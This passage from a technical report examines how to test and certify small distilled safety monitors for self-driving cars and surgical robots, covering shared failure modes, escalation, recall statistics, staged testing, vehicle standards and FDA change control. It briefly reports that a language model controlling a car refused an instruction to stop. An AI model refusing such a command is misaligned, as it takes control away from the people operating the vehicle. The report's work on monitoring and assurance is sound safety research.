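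The same table shows the limits of a popular remedy, logging disagreements and retraining on them. A fleet operator could run the large model overnight on the day's recordings, have a person review each disagreement, and add the corrected cases to the training data. In the example, this would reveal 40 of the student's 120 misses. The other 80 cause no disagreement, so they would never be added to the training data.

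The small monitor and the larger model it was distilled from can both miss the same hazard. Finding such hazards requires a signal from outside both models, such as hard braking, a driver taking over or a complaint from the public. Random checks are slow. If one recording in 10,000 contains a hazard of this kind, a person has to watch about 10,000 to find one.

### Failing together with the driving model

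A monitor is most valuable when the driving or surgical model has made a mistake, so its recall in those cases matters more than its overall recall. Suppose a driving model mishandles 10 of 1,000 hazards, and the monitor misses 10% of all hazards. If their errors are independent, the monitor will miss about one of the 10 mishandled hazards. But if low sun impairs both models, the monitor might miss six of the 10, even though its overall recall could still be 90%.

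Shared parts make it likely that a robot and its monitor will fail on the same inputs. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, most robot models that turn images and instructions into movements inherit an image encoder trained on web data, such as CLIP or SigLIP, and developers usually leave it frozen or nearly so. *I-FailSense* (2025), a failure monitor for robots, also uses a frozen SigLIP encoder. If it monitored a robot with the same encoder, an object that the encoder represents badly could mislead both.

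Using different components for the two tasks addresses this directly. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two failure scores for robots. One works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations, and the other when it retries the same action endlessly. Each did well on some tasks, but only the combination was reliable across all of them. For cars, *Vision and Language* (2026) describes a lightweight screening method that measures how closely each camera frame matches a phrase such as "hazard on the road". It needs no labels for particular hazards, so it might catch hazards that a student model never trained on. But it relies on a general image-text model, so engineers would have to check that the driving model does not use the same one.

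A different sensor gives better protection than a different network that uses the same camera. In Tempe, the radar detected the pedestrian more than three seconds before she became visible in the forward camera's recording.

Combining detectors also adds false alarms. If two independent monitors each miss 10% of hazards and wrongly flag 2.5% of safe runs, responding to an alarm from either one cuts the miss rate to 1% but raises the false-alarm rate to nearly 5%. Developers should measure the combined miss rate on cases that the driving model got wrong, because the monitors may not be independent.

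### Passing doubtful cases to a larger model

A distilled model could handle the easy cases and pass the doubtful ones to a larger model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SafeRoute* with two versions of Llama Guard 3. On one benchmark, the one-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 0.67 and the eight-billion-parameter version had 0.71. An ideal selector, which would use the larger model only where it was right and the smaller one was wrong, would reach 0.81 while sending the larger model just 5% of the cases. This is well above the larger model's own score because the smaller model is often right where the larger one is wrong.

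The difficulty is choosing which 5% of cases to send. The small model's own uncertainty identified the right cases poorly, with an average F1 score of 0.35 over six benchmarks, and standard calibration methods made the selection worse. A separate small network, trained to identify the right cases from the small model's internal values, reached 0.50 and did better on five of the six benchmarks. Its developers warn that it depends on training data that represent the cases it will be used on.

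The small model's uncertainty indicates that it might be wrong, but not whether the large model would do better. The large model never receives the cases that the small model gets wrong with confidence. Confidence may be especially unreliable for driving, because Lian and colleagues found that their large models were less sure of their answers about driving than about general images. Training the student to copy the teacher's probabilities as well as the human answers lowered its scores for all three skills.

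At ten frames a second, escalating 5% of a car's frames means one query every two seconds. A model that takes four seconds per answer can't keep up if it handles queries one at a time. The car still needs a safe way to wait for each answer. Escalation can therefore cancel some false alarms and settle some borderline cases, but it can't make up for a student model that confidently classifies a hazard as safe.

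### Limiting where the machine operates

An operator can also restrict the machine to the conditions its monitor was tested in. *BD-HazardVLM* (2026) points out that common driving datasets reflect road conditions very unlike the dense, loosely organised mixed traffic of Bangladesh, so recall measured on those datasets is a poor guide to recall in Dhaka. The same applies to a surgical monitor tested with one endoscope on one procedure and then used with others.

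Of the four remedies, restricting the operating conditions helps a small monitor most, because it narrows the range of situations the student has to learn. If the operator also lowers the speed limit, the deadline gets longer and a larger model may meet it. But the system also has to detect when the machine leaves the permitted conditions, for instance when fog sets in halfway through a trip. Unexpected hazards also occur on well-mapped streets, and even a car confined to a few districts of Austin will eventually encounter an officer directing traffic.

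### How many hazards a recall claim needs

Suppose a monitor has caught every one of n independent hazards. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a miss rate below 10%, a monitor has to catch about 30 hazards without a miss. Below 1% takes about 300, and below 0.1% about 3,000. Each miss raises the requirement:

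| Misses in the test | Hazards needed to show fewer than 1% misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 5 | 1,050 |

A monitor needs a true miss rate well below 1% to be likely to pass a test of 300 hazards with no misses. At a miss rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of passing.

The published evidence is thin by this standard. The surgical monitor of Huang and colleagues caught all 20 slipping needles from the wrist camera, which shows only that it misses fewer than about 14% of such slips. Brusnicki and colleagues' student caught 91% of roughly 510 anomalous images, so its recall on that dataset is probably between 88% and 93%, well below 99%.

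The hazards also have to be independent. Three hundred frames of one stopped bus count as a single hazard, because errors tend to repeat from frame to frame. Adejumo and colleagues' 235 clips come from only 15 families of scenarios. A common correction is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of clips per family and ρ is how strongly results within a family go together, from 0 to 1. With 110 anomalous clips, about 7.3 per family and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the clips carry as much information as 26 independent ones.

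The time needed to collect 300 hazards depends on the kind of hazard. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 passes one stopped school bus a week, the fleet encounters 300 in about a day. If the whole fleet encounters one rolling police roadblock a month, collecting 300 takes 25 years. If surgeons come close to clipping the wrong duct in one of every 200 gallbladder operations (an assumed rate), collecting 300 such cases requires recording 60,000 operations. High recall averaged over all hazards can hide a complete failure on the rare ones, so a claim about recall should name the kinds of hazard it covers. It should also count late alarms as misses.

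### Staged and simulated hazards

Developers can stage 300 hazards in a week, and for some dangers staging is the only ethical way to test. But the 3/n bound then applies only to staged hazards. Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor missed the robot's own failures about nine times as often as staged ones. One plausible reason is that people stage failures they can imagine and recognise, which are also easy to see.

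A low miss rate in simulation may not hold on real roads. LSRE flagged every school-bus event in its test at least once. The reported rates are consistent with 200 such events, which would put the miss rate below 1.5%. But all the events were variations on two simulated settings, and half came from the same set of clips as the training data. A real bus may have mud on its stop arm or stand in the glare of a low sun.

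Staged tests are better at revealing a monitor's weaknesses than at showing that it is safe. A monitor that misses a simulated bus in plain view will probably miss real ones too. Developers can vary one factor at a time, such as the angle of the sun, to find where recall drops sharply. A sensible programme would use thousands of simulated hazards to search for weaknesses and a smaller set of real ones to measure how much simulated recall overstates real recall. Adejumo and colleagues took a step in this direction by deriving 42 of their 112 paired scenarios from documented incidents.

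### The vehicle standards

ISO 26262, which defines the fault-tolerant time interval, covers faults, so a monitor that runs perfectly but overlooks a school bus falls under ISO 21448 instead. That standard covers systems that work as designed but are unsafe because the design is not good enough for the situation. Its 2022 edition sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no recall figure, so the company has to choose and defend its own criteria.

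ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues used it with ISO 21448 to build a safety argument for a car that takes spoken commands through a large language model. They applied ISO 21448 to delay and ISO/PAS 8800 to whether the model's behaviour matches what people intend. The second question proved practical, since one of the models refused an instruction to stop. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests measures such as adversarial and robustness testing, but these were not enough to complete the argument, which left open, among other things, how a safety monitor would operate.

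They also stress that a carmaker has little control over how a general-purpose model was trained. Distillation solves part of this problem because the carmaker chooses the student's training scenes, holds its weights and decides when to update it. But the labels still come from a teacher that the carmaker can't inspect, which makes a test set with independent labels even more important.

### Giving a simple component the last word

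Runtime assurance is a design in which a simple, verified component can always override the actions proposed by a complex one. An early example is Simplex, which switches from a capable controller to a verified one. The most useful rule for a distilled monitor is that it can add caution but never remove it. For example, it can request braking for a school bus, but it can't cancel emergency braking triggered by a distance check, even if it rates the scene as safe with high confidence.

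The verified component still enforces distance and speed limits when the student model misses something, which reduces the harm from the miss. It can also reduce the harm from a false alarm, for example by braking gently when another car is close behind. In a surgical robot, fixed limits on speed and force could serve the same purpose.

But the verified component can't recognise a school bus's stop arm. The whole system's recall on semantic hazards is therefore the student's recall, and runtime assurance doesn't reduce the number of test hazards needed to prove that recall.

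### When a retrained student is a changed device

A monitor built into a surgical robot is part of a medical device, so giving the student model new weights changes the device, even if the model's architecture and purpose stay the same. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Retraining that follows the plan's protocol and meets its acceptance criteria then needs no new marketing submission, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains. If the new version fails a criterion, FDA guidance recommends that the maker record the failure and keep the old version in place. Without a plan, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally requires a new submission, and retraining a safety monitor could easily have such an effect.

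The FDA first finalized this guidance in December 2024. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) cites a 2025 version, consulted in October 2026. The agency's broader guidance on AI-enabled device software was still a draft when *Beyond Component Testing* appeared in July 2026.

The change-control guidance calls for a justified reference standard, meaning a defensible source of correct answers, and for test data that developers keep locked away. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models that act as judges. The same paper describes a 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices that raises the question of how to evaluate a machine that supervises another machine. It proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of updates that an AI judge has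 selected. That would also be a good rule for a student model retrained on a teacher's labels.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* notes that the EU AI Act similarly treats retraining as a substantial modification only if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it. For medical devices, *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) argues that the maker should document what kind of change it made, how much of the model changed and whether the change is permanent, rather than recording only that the model "was updated".

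The locked test set is the expensive part of such a plan, because a maker that retrains frequently has to keep collecting new hazards for testing as well as for training. When a student misses a hazard in the field, developers need to add that hazard to its next round of training, but once they have trained on it, they can't use it as evidence. If they test ten successive students on the same 300 hazards and keep the one with the best result, the 3/n bound no longer holds, because that student may have been lucky on those 300.
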